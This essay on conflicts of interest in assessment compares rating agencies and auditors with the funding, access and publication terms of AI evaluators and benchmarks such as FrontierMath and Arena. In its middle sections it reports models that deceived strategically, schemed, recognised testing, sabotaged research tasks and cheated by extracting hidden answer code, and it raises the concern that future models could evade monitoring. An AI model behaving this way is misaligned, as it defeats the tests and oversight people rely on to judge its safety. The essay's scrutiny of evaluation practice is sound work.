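The agencies seem to have rated their consulting clients too generously. Baghai and Becker found that, among companies with the same rating, those that bought consulting were more likely to default within a year, and the difference grew with the size of the payment. If the clients had deserved their higher ratings, because consulting taught the agency more about them or helped them improve, they should have defaulted no more often than other companies with the same rating.

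However, the default test provides little evidence about whether agencies were too kind to their biggest and safest clients. No company rated AA or AAA defaulted in the following year, yet those two categories contain about 65% of the cases in which a company bought consulting. The test therefore depends on the remaining cases, roughly 35%, in which the company had a lower rating.

It also does not fully establish that consulting money caused the higher ratings. A company could give its consulting work to whichever agency already rated it most generously, and the figures would look much the same. That would still be troubling, because agencies would learn that generosity brings in business. But banning consulting would then remove only one of the ways companies can reward a lenient agency.

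Bonds are especially well suited to this kind of research because the issuer eventually pays or defaults. Even with Gartner's full client list, a researcher would have no equally clear event to show that a vendor hadn't deserved to be a Leader. The Connecticut Supreme Court also distinguished rating securities from rating products, but on other grounds.

### Does it help to disclose a conflict?

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy meant to deal with conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The idea is that people who know an adviser has a conflict will trust the advice less and make better decisions.

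*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes a laboratory experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest. Some participants estimated how much money was in a jar of coins that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Others got a closer look and advised them. The researchers paid some advisers when the estimates were accurate and others when the estimates were high, and they varied whether estimators knew that their adviser was paid for high estimates.

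Disclosure made people somewhat more sceptical, but not enough. Advisers also exaggerated more after disclosing their conflict, for which Cain and colleagues give two reasons. Advisers expected people to discount their advice, so they inflated it to compensate. They also felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing.

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects can combine. Suppose a jar holds $18. Without disclosure, the adviser says $22, and the other person subtracts $2 and guesses $20. With disclosure, the adviser says $26, and the other person subtracts $4 and guesses $22. The discount is twice as large with disclosure, but the guess is $4 too high instead of $2.

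The same three researchers tested both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) and again found that both mechanisms led advisers to give more biased advice. In a later coin-jar study, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested whether reputation would solve the problem by making advisers worry about what clients would think of them, as most professionals do. They still conclude that compulsory disclosure can make things worse, and add that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

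Some experiments, however, found that disclosure does less harm, or even helps, when advisers get feedback, face sanctions or work under professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments favourable to disclosure are often unrealistic. They argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying, which is rarely obvious in a doctor's office. The objection is fair, but Cain is defending his own earlier work, and the coin-jar experiments aren't very realistic either, because a student guessing the value of a jar has only one adviser, while professional buyers can check references and consult several analysts before spending millions on software.

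Disclosing that a conflict exists is different from disclosing how large it is. Gartner's general disclosure does only the first, while the Indian rule also requires disclosure of which companies buy consulting. All of Baghai and Becker's evidence of bias comes from after the rule took effect, so the rule didn't eliminate the bias, though they suspect that disclosure may have reduced it. Without the rule, they couldn't have measured the bias. A disclosure that does little for an ordinary reader can still be useful to a researcher or regulator with the time to compare thousands of ratings.

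### Where the findings agree and clash

Pollution auditors in Gujarat, bond raters in the 1970s and Indian credit rating agencies gave more favourable assessments when the party they assessed paid them, or paid them more. Written safeguards didn't prevent this among the Gujarat auditors or the Indian agencies. The size of the effect varied widely, from auditors falsely passing more than a quarter of pollution readings to an average difference of less than a third of a notch in credit ratings. Researchers found no effect on going-concern opinions.

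One plausible explanation is the risk of getting caught. Gujarat's regulator barely looked at the audits before the experiment, while an American auditor who misses a bankruptcy can end up in court. No study has tested this explanation across markets, but the fall in false reports after the Gujarat reforms fits it well. The contrast between going-concern opinions and discretionary accruals fits too, because a subjective judgement about profits is much harder to prove wrong than a failure to warn of bankruptcy.

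The findings conflict most directly on whether payment also makes a rater better informed. Ratings predicted defaults better after issuers began paying for them in the 1970s, but Indian companies that bought consulting from their rating agency defaulted more often than their ratings implied. This may be because a rating fee pays someone to study the company, while a consulting fee can reward the agency without adding anything to the rating. Advice to software vendors falls between the two, because analysts learn about the product on the calls that vendors pay for.

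## Who pays AI evaluators, and on what terms

No published study appears to have tested whether payment changes AI evaluators' findings, as the Gujarat experiment did for pollution auditors. But researchers have started to trace evaluators' funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders.

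Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Others ran about 166, or roughly two per system card. Several developers use the same outside evaluators, and some of these evaluators get money from developers whose models they help to test. The evaluators' funding comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

This concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce, according to the paper. Even if funders picked evaluators by lottery, a few would get a large share by luck. Researchers usually allow for this by simulating the lottery many times and counting how often the result is as concentrated as the real one. The paper's result isn't very surprising, because funders don't choose at random and few of them specialise in AI testing. It suggests that losing one or two funders could hurt much of the field, but not that any funder has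 influenced a finding.

The figures also depend on what developers and evaluators disclose. Developers write the system cards, so the count leaves out any test they don't mention. It also leaves out undisclosed money, which some evaluators may not be free to disclose. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) make the terms of the agreement confidential, and those terms presumably include the fee. METR (2026) says its own confidentiality policy covers funding and relationships with AI labs, among other subjects. The developers' share of the money could therefore be higher than the map suggests.

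### Where five evaluators get their money

The table summarises what evaluators, developers and news reports have made public about five outside evaluators. Tokens are the units of text that developers use to measure and charge for model use.

| | Main income | What developers provide | Other business with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Model access and free tokens, but no fees | No paid work |
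| Apollo Research | Fees, investors and some philanthropy | Model access and fees | Monitoring tools for AI agents |
| Irregular | Investors and customers | Model access and fees | Defensive tools and security advice |
| SecureBio | Partly unknown | Model access; fees unknown | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Model access | A continuing collaboration with Anthropic |

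METR tests how much AI agents can do without supervision. Its donors include several foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it now refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

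METR says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI lists credits for using its models as a form of compensation it offers outside assessors, so whether METR counts as unpaid depends on whose definition one uses. Free tokens are a weaker inducement than cash, since METR can't pay salaries with them. But if a developer stopped supplying them, METR would have to buy its own or run fewer tests.

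Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend. It first relied heavily on philanthropy, including a grant of about $2.2 million recommended by Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) invited more donations, and Apollo Research (2024) said in the accompanying report that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time.

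According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research now generally charges its clients a fair market price for its work. It refuses any job where payment depends on the outcome, and it turns down separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation.

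OpenAI likewise says it never makes payment contingent on results. These promises cover the fee for one evaluation, but the developer still decides whom to hire for the next. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that developers' freedom to shop around gives evaluators, who want repeat business, a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's auditors were in the same position.

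Dave and colleagues tried to model this problem by making the evaluator in their simulated market a company that gets part of its income from submission fees. Their results aren't much help, because they ran the simulation only twice with language models making the decisions, and market share didn't move between developers as they had expected from a simpler, rule-based version.

Apollo Research's record gives some reason to doubt that fees have made it timid. Its *Scheming research* lists 16 evaluations for system cards, 12 of them for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta. In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. A year later it found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested ("evaluation awareness") at the highest rate Apollo had observed.

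Both findings concern developers who use Apollo much less often than OpenAI does. But Apollo also reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's o1 had used scheming as a strategy, and in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. Unless a second evaluator repeats the tests, nobody can tell from these findings whether Apollo treats OpenAI, its most frequent partner, more gently.

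Apollo's newer business creates a conflict much closer to Gartner's. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It had raised money from investors to build safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents, and planned to sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using them. A developer could then buy Apollo's monitor, Watcher (Apollo Research, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*), while Apollo also evaluates that developer.

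Apollo is building the product arm separately from its research. Indian credit-rating agencies also kept their consulting in separate subsidiaries, but still gave slightly higher ratings to companies that bought it. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The other two directors can outvote the independent director, who could still see a problem and object. The published summary of Apollo's conflict policy doesn't mention product sales to developers it evaluates.

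Irregular, which tests whether models could help with cyberattacks, already sells testing and advice. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it advises on security roadmaps, compliance and deployment policy, and also offers defensive tools. Irregular has contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and government clients, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million of investment, led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and said its annual revenue had reached millions of dollars.

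OpenAI has cited Irregular's evaluations in several system cards, including the one for GPT-5. If Irregular helps a developer design its defences and later tests them, it may be judging its own advice, which is the problem Real Story Group saw in analysts who had helped shape a vendor's strategy. Advising the developer could also make the tests better, because Irregular would know where the weak points are. Investors have put $80 million into Irregular and will want it to keep its few large AI customers.

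SecureBio's income is harder to trace. It tests whether AI could help someone misuse biology, and OpenAI used its Virology Capabilities Test on GPT-5. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors and says some decline, but it doesn't say which ones, so it's unclear from its statement whether SecureBio accepted payment. A grant list copied on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, includes SecureBio's work on evaluating AI agents.

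Investments can create a conflict even when a developer pays an evaluator nothing. Gartner bans its analysts from owning shares in the sectors they cover. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks and does some paid work for industry, invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. It has disclosed this practice, and it holds the shares in a diversified portfolio, so one benchmark score would hardly change the portfolio's value.

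### What evaluators get to see, and for how long

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that nobody forces developers to use outside experts and that developers "kind of write their own rules". Brundage now runs an institute that campaigns for independent audits, but developers describe the arrangement in much the same way.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, described its members' practices in a report on third-party assessments. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments should go, based on what they think is most likely to produce useful results. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the information necessary. It presents outside assessment as a complement to developers' internal work, not a replacement for it.

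Assessors may do different jobs under these arrangements. Some check a developer's tests by repeating them, reviewing the methods or asking whether the results support its safety claims. Others test the model using methods they choose themselves. A developer may also hire outsiders because it lacks expertise in a field such as biology or needs extra staff during a busy period. The Forum acknowledges that this last kind of work is less about judging safety claims. A system card that lists many outside partners may therefore reflect less independent scrutiny than it seems to.

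Repeating every test isn't always practical. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous somebody else could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers could have run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the process in response and published which recommendations it had rejected and why. Readers can check that record, although the reviewers still depended on data OpenAI had produced.

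*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read the output, sometimes including the chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all the internals and retrain the model.

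Most evaluators get black-box access for days rather than weeks. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers set such limits because evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and because supervising them takes staff time and can interfere with a release date. The researchers think developers could manage these risks with the kinds of controls other industries use, such as temporary accounts and records of what each visitor opened.

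Giving evaluators little time with a model can make it look safer than it is. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 dangerous tasks, but a fault in the test software makes it fail 20 of those 60. An evaluator with four days may miss the fault and report a score of 40, while one with a month can find it and rerun the tests. Errors can also overstate what a model can do, and more time helps catch those too. But an evaluator who can't get the best performance out of a model will tend to understate its abilities, which usually suits a developer that wants to release it.

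Some recent evaluators have had better terms. For its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a second version it called "railfree", the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This was still black-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definition. In November 2026 Apollo Research described a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months at OpenAI, covering training, testing and the internal use of models. An evaluator can learn far more in four months than in a week, but may also grow closer to the people whose work it is judging. Some insiders suspect this happens to analysts who talk to a vendor every week.

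### Who approves the evaluator's report

OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements. Assessors can publish their work only after OpenAI reviews it and approves it in writing. OpenAI says this is to protect confidential information and check facts. Analyst firms give vendors much less power, since a vendor can dispute errors but can't stop publication.

OpenAI's contract excerpts also define what an evaluator must keep secret, including any output from a model, or version of a model, that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date. If an evaluator finds a serious problem in an early version and OpenAI releases only a later one, the finding may therefore stay confidential. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model would probably be obsolete.

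METR says OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check for confidential information, not approve its conclusions on safety, and it says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

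The informal understanding seems to have held, though OpenAI had little reason to break it. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A finding that could delay a major release would be a much stronger test of whether a developer respects such an understanding.

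Developers do not always have the right to approve an evaluator's report. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, it noted that no other report on its website had needed a developer's approval. In early 2026 it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

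The four companies could still limit what METR published in other ways. They could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also leave the project without an announcement at any point before they approved the use of their information, so readers of METR's report can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Gartner and Forrester don't let vendors withdraw from their ratings.

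### What appears in the system card

The developer writes the system card, even when an outside evaluator writes its own report. OpenAI summarizes outside evaluations in its cards and helps some assessors publish longer accounts separately. Its contract excerpts restrict what an assessor can publish but do not require OpenAI to let the assessor approve the summary. The full contracts may include that requirement, and a developer that misquoted an evaluator would risk a public correction if the evaluator was free to make one.

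A summary can be accurate and still misleading. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer, and METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted those attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
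|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR published all three results and said that none was a robust measure of the model's abilities. A developer that wanted the model to look manageable could quote only the 11.3 hours from METR's standard method, so readers need the evaluator's own account. The example also shows that testing a model can involve almost as much judgement as weighting the criteria for a Magic Quadrant, even though each result is easier to check.

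Developers will sometimes prefer the more alarming result. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that finding dangerous abilities in a model also advertises how capable it is. A developer can promote such findings by choosing which evaluators to use and what to feature in the system card. A test that finds a model good at hacking may worry a regulator but impress a customer, so it is less obvious which way a commercial conflict would bias an AI evaluation than an analyst firm's rating, where the vendor wants to be named a Leader.

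### Dependence without a fee

METR is the best example of access dependence because it charges nothing. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026 and labels 12 of them partnerships with developers. The other three had no company involvement, and all cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that release their models' weights. METR also tests some other companies' models on its own after release, but it needs an invitation to test a model that isn't public yet.

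Relying on invitations affects how an evaluator behaves. In its frontier risk report, METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It said this was part of the reason it let participants leave quietly and set a relatively high bar for challenging their redactions. It also tried not to encourage obvious comparisons between the companies, although a buyer or regulator might have found those especially useful.

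METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful editor would cut such claims anyway, though a flattering claim with equally thin support might have survived more easily. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it published anything false. It describes being gentler in its process and in what it left out, which outsiders would have had trouble detecting if METR hadn't disclosed it.

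Depending on a developer also limits what an evaluator can verify. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was so uncertain that it based its conclusion partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR was also reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported incidents of misbehaviour by the model. It added that outsiders would need deep access to internal systems to establish whether a future model is just getting better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI controls that access, so METR can't secure it by raising more money from donors.

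Analyst firms face a milder version of this problem, because they can still rate a vendor that refuses to cooperate. An unreleased AI model has no customers, and few people outside the developer have used it.

### What government money changes

A government-funded evaluator doesn't need fees from developers, so it can lose a developer's goodwill without losing its budget. It may also have expertise or classified information that a private evaluator lacks. But public funding doesn't guarantee access to models. The UK AI Security Institute, like Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes its tests as part of "an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic". A law could require developers to provide access, whoever pays for the tests.

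Government evaluation also overlaps with the private funding network. The UK institute contracted Apollo Research to develop tests for deception and helps fund METR. Open Philanthropy paid for benchmarks that the British and American government institutes used to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. A government evaluator can therefore be financially independent of developers but still rely on tests that the same small group of funders chose to support. That could give the funders some influence over which risks governments look for.

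Founders Pledge, which directs donations to charities, says the British and American institutes and the European AI Office need subcontractors or outside expertise just to do their basic jobs. It made five grants in this area in the first half of 2026, so it has an interest in showing that the need is real. If governments hire the same evaluators that developers pay, they will also have to deal with those evaluators' conflicts of interest.

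Publicly funded evaluators depend on politicians. Founders Pledge warns that governments can dismantle them, and a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome an embarrassing report about one of those companies. A public evaluator with a secure budget and a legal right of access to models would be better protected from both developers and ministers than one that has to negotiate access to each model.

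## Two disputes over AI benchmarks

Outside evaluators usually test unreleased models in private, so it is hard to tell whether a developer's money or cooperation affected a result. Benchmarks and public rankings leave more evidence. Two of them, FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena, drew public criticism in 2025, and the organisations that run them replied in some detail. The cases show several ways a developer can gain an advantage without paying for a better score. They don't show how common this is, since people mostly investigate benchmarks they already doubt.

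### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI kept nearly all of them secret, because a model trained on the answers could score well without being good at mathematics. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email.

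On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, up from 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper on the benchmark. Earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI, and its involvement became public only with the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

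Many contributors to FrontierMath still didn't know that OpenAI had funded it. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a user complained about this and said they had heard second-hand that OpenAI could see the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that OpenAI did have access to most of them. He said the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding or access until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. "We own this error," he wrote, adding that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

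Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave more detail about the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was withholding so it could test models on problems whose answers no developer had seen. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

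The contract only partly explains Epoch AI's silence. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but had not done so consistently. But it could test any developer's models on the problems and publish the results. OpenAI's outside safety assessors have less freedom, because OpenAI must approve their reports.

### What OpenAI could gain from seeing the problems

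Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on FrontierMath. Some readers wanted the promise in writing, though one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

Other readers pointed out that a developer can benefit from having a test's problems without training on them. It can run each experimental version of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score. After many rounds, the model will suit that test unusually well. Other developers couldn't do this with FrontierMath, because only OpenAI had the problems.

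There is no evidence in this exchange that OpenAI did either. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was legitimate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. He also said the held-out set was still being developed, whereas Besiroglu had written as if it already existed. Epoch AI's later statement supports Glazer's version.

A held-out set of 50 problems can also detect only a fairly large advantage. Because of chance, a model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score anywhere from 13% to 37% on 50 new ones. If it scored 25% on the 250 problems OpenAI had seen in full and 18% on the other 50, nobody could tell whether access had helped. The gap would have to be about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

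### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell contributors and the public from the start about sponsors and their access to data. Its benchmark page now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI also commissioned Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, 20 of these are held out, a much larger share than in the original.

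Unlike Gartner and Forrester, Epoch AI publishes a list of its paid work. The list names OpenAI and Google DeepMind as clients in 2026 and describes each project, but it doesn't give the fees and may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI probably doesn't depend heavily on either company, since its *Support us* page lists a $22.7 million donation in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly known as Open Philanthropy.

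The benchmark also had errors unrelated to who paid for it, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Secrecy may have let the errors go unnoticed, because few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could check the questions. OpenAI paid Epoch AI for an audit of the FrontierMath data that same year, so the sponsor's access may have helped to find some of the errors.

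Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A computer checks any proposed solution. A sponsor can't see the answers early, because nobody has them when a problem enters the benchmark, though the sponsor could still practise on the questions.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Votes cast after the site reveals the names don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's FAQ.

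Arena ranks models using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each competitor a strength, because a simple count of wins would overrate models that mostly faced weak opponents. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the first should win a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of their contests, so a model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in 75% of votes. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, which lets Arena rank two models that have never met from their results against shared opponents.

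Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one used to rate chess players. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model with a 10-point lead should win just over 51%. Near the top of the ranking, several models can be within a few points of each other.

### The case against Arena

In early April 2025, Meta submitted to Arena a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena promised to add the publicly available version and update its policies, and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

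Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, at the end of the month. They analysed records of about 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers. They argued mainly that Arena let a few large developers test many unreleased variants of a model under code names, see the scores privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic groups.

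Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models are on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models. That gave them a reason to find fault, but they disclosed it, and outsiders can check some of their figures against Arena's public data.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied that the company had a secret policy or favoured large developers. It said any developer could submit as many variants as LMArena had room for, and that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

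A year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the group then running Arena, had announced that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, get the results privately and withdraw a model. But it described testing only one model at a time. In its response, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old wording had left this unclear. A small developer could have read the policy without realising that a competitor might test 27 variants.

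### Why the best of several scores is too high

Testing several variants can raise a model's published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer has ten variants, each as good as its opponents, and Arena collects 1,000 votes on each. Each variant should win 500, but some will win more because they get easier questions or more sympathetic voters. The top scorer of the ten will win about 524 on average, which puts its score roughly 17 points too high.

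The table shows the average number of points a developer gains by publishing only its best score. The calculation assumes that there are no ties, that opponents' scores are known exactly and that luck affects each variant separately.

| Equally good variants tested | Extra points with 1,000 votes each | Extra points with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
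| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

The developer in this example gains only because it gets more attempts and can hide the ones that went badly. Nobody pays for a rating, and no voter favours the developer. More votes reduce the gain because luck matters less in a larger sample.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can exploit noise by publishing only the better score.

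The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the effect. In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and in another, about 50 points from 20 variants. Arena's simulation produced a gain of only about 11 points from 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the critics' simulation mixed luck with real differences in quality, and that the critics had chosen the size of those differences arbitrarily. Arena's estimate seems more realistic for variants that are equally good.

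Real variants usually aren't equally good, though. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Arena argued that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. That defence is reasonable if the winning variant is better for users in general, but weaker if it is only better at winning votes on Arena, as Meta's customised model may have been.

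Arena also argued that the error disappears as new votes come in. If a developer picks the best of 27 variants after 1,000 votes each, the winner's score starts about 22 points too high. After 3,000 new votes, its combined score is 5 to 6 points too high. But the error is largest when a model launches, and The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that developers often cite Arena rankings at launch.

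### Who gets the voters' questions

A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every question visitors send to that model, so developers whose models appear most often collect the most data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with downloadable weights but not fully open code and data together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.

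Arena responded that open models made up 40.9% of its official figures, not the 8.8% it attributed to its critics. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Adding the 8.9% that Singh and colleagues reported for fully open models to the 29.7% gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, regardless of who built them.

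The data could help a developer prepare for future voters, because people often ask the same things. About 7% of the questions Cohere received through Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To see how much the data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it and compared each with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena.

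| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate but did not improve its general knowledge. Arena objected that an AI model, not human voters, had judged the answers, so the experiment couldn't show that a model would gain as much on the site itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but it still seems likely that a developer with more of the voters' questions would be better at answering future ones.

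Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and nearly 90% of the open ones. Retirement cuts off data and can also make a score misleading. If visitors start asking more programming questions, for example, the score of a retired model that is good at programming can't rise as it should.

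### What Arena changed and what it kept

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena did neither. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows developers to test multiple variants before release, subject to the system's constraints, and Arena still gives them the results privately.

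Arena did make other changes. In its 2025 response, it planned to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label to any model tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of variants, until it has "enough" votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and, since July 2025, a log of changes to its methods.

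The rules on model identity are stricter too. A developer that wants a score on launch day, before its model is generally available, must confirm in writing that Arena's version is identical to the one it will release. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or keep Arena from publishing the score. These rules address the Llama 4 problem quite well, but a developer can still choose among private variants.

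### What ranking publishers sell to developers

Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025. According to LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, model developers and other companies can buy detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's visitors, along with samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. OpenAI, Google and xAI were among the companies using the evaluations to improve their models, according to Arena's January 2026 press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*.

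Arena's chief executive announced that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million by June 2026 (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*). This figure projects recent sales over a full year, and Arena doesn't say how much of it comes from developers it ranks. Customers pay for what they use, according to The Next Web, so an unhappy customer could cut its spending without waiting for a contract to expire.

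Arena ranks developers' models and also sells those developers information that can help them rank higher. This is the closest parallel in AI to analyst firms' advisory services. A developer that pays can learn what voters prefer, much as a paying vendor can learn what a Gartner analyst values.

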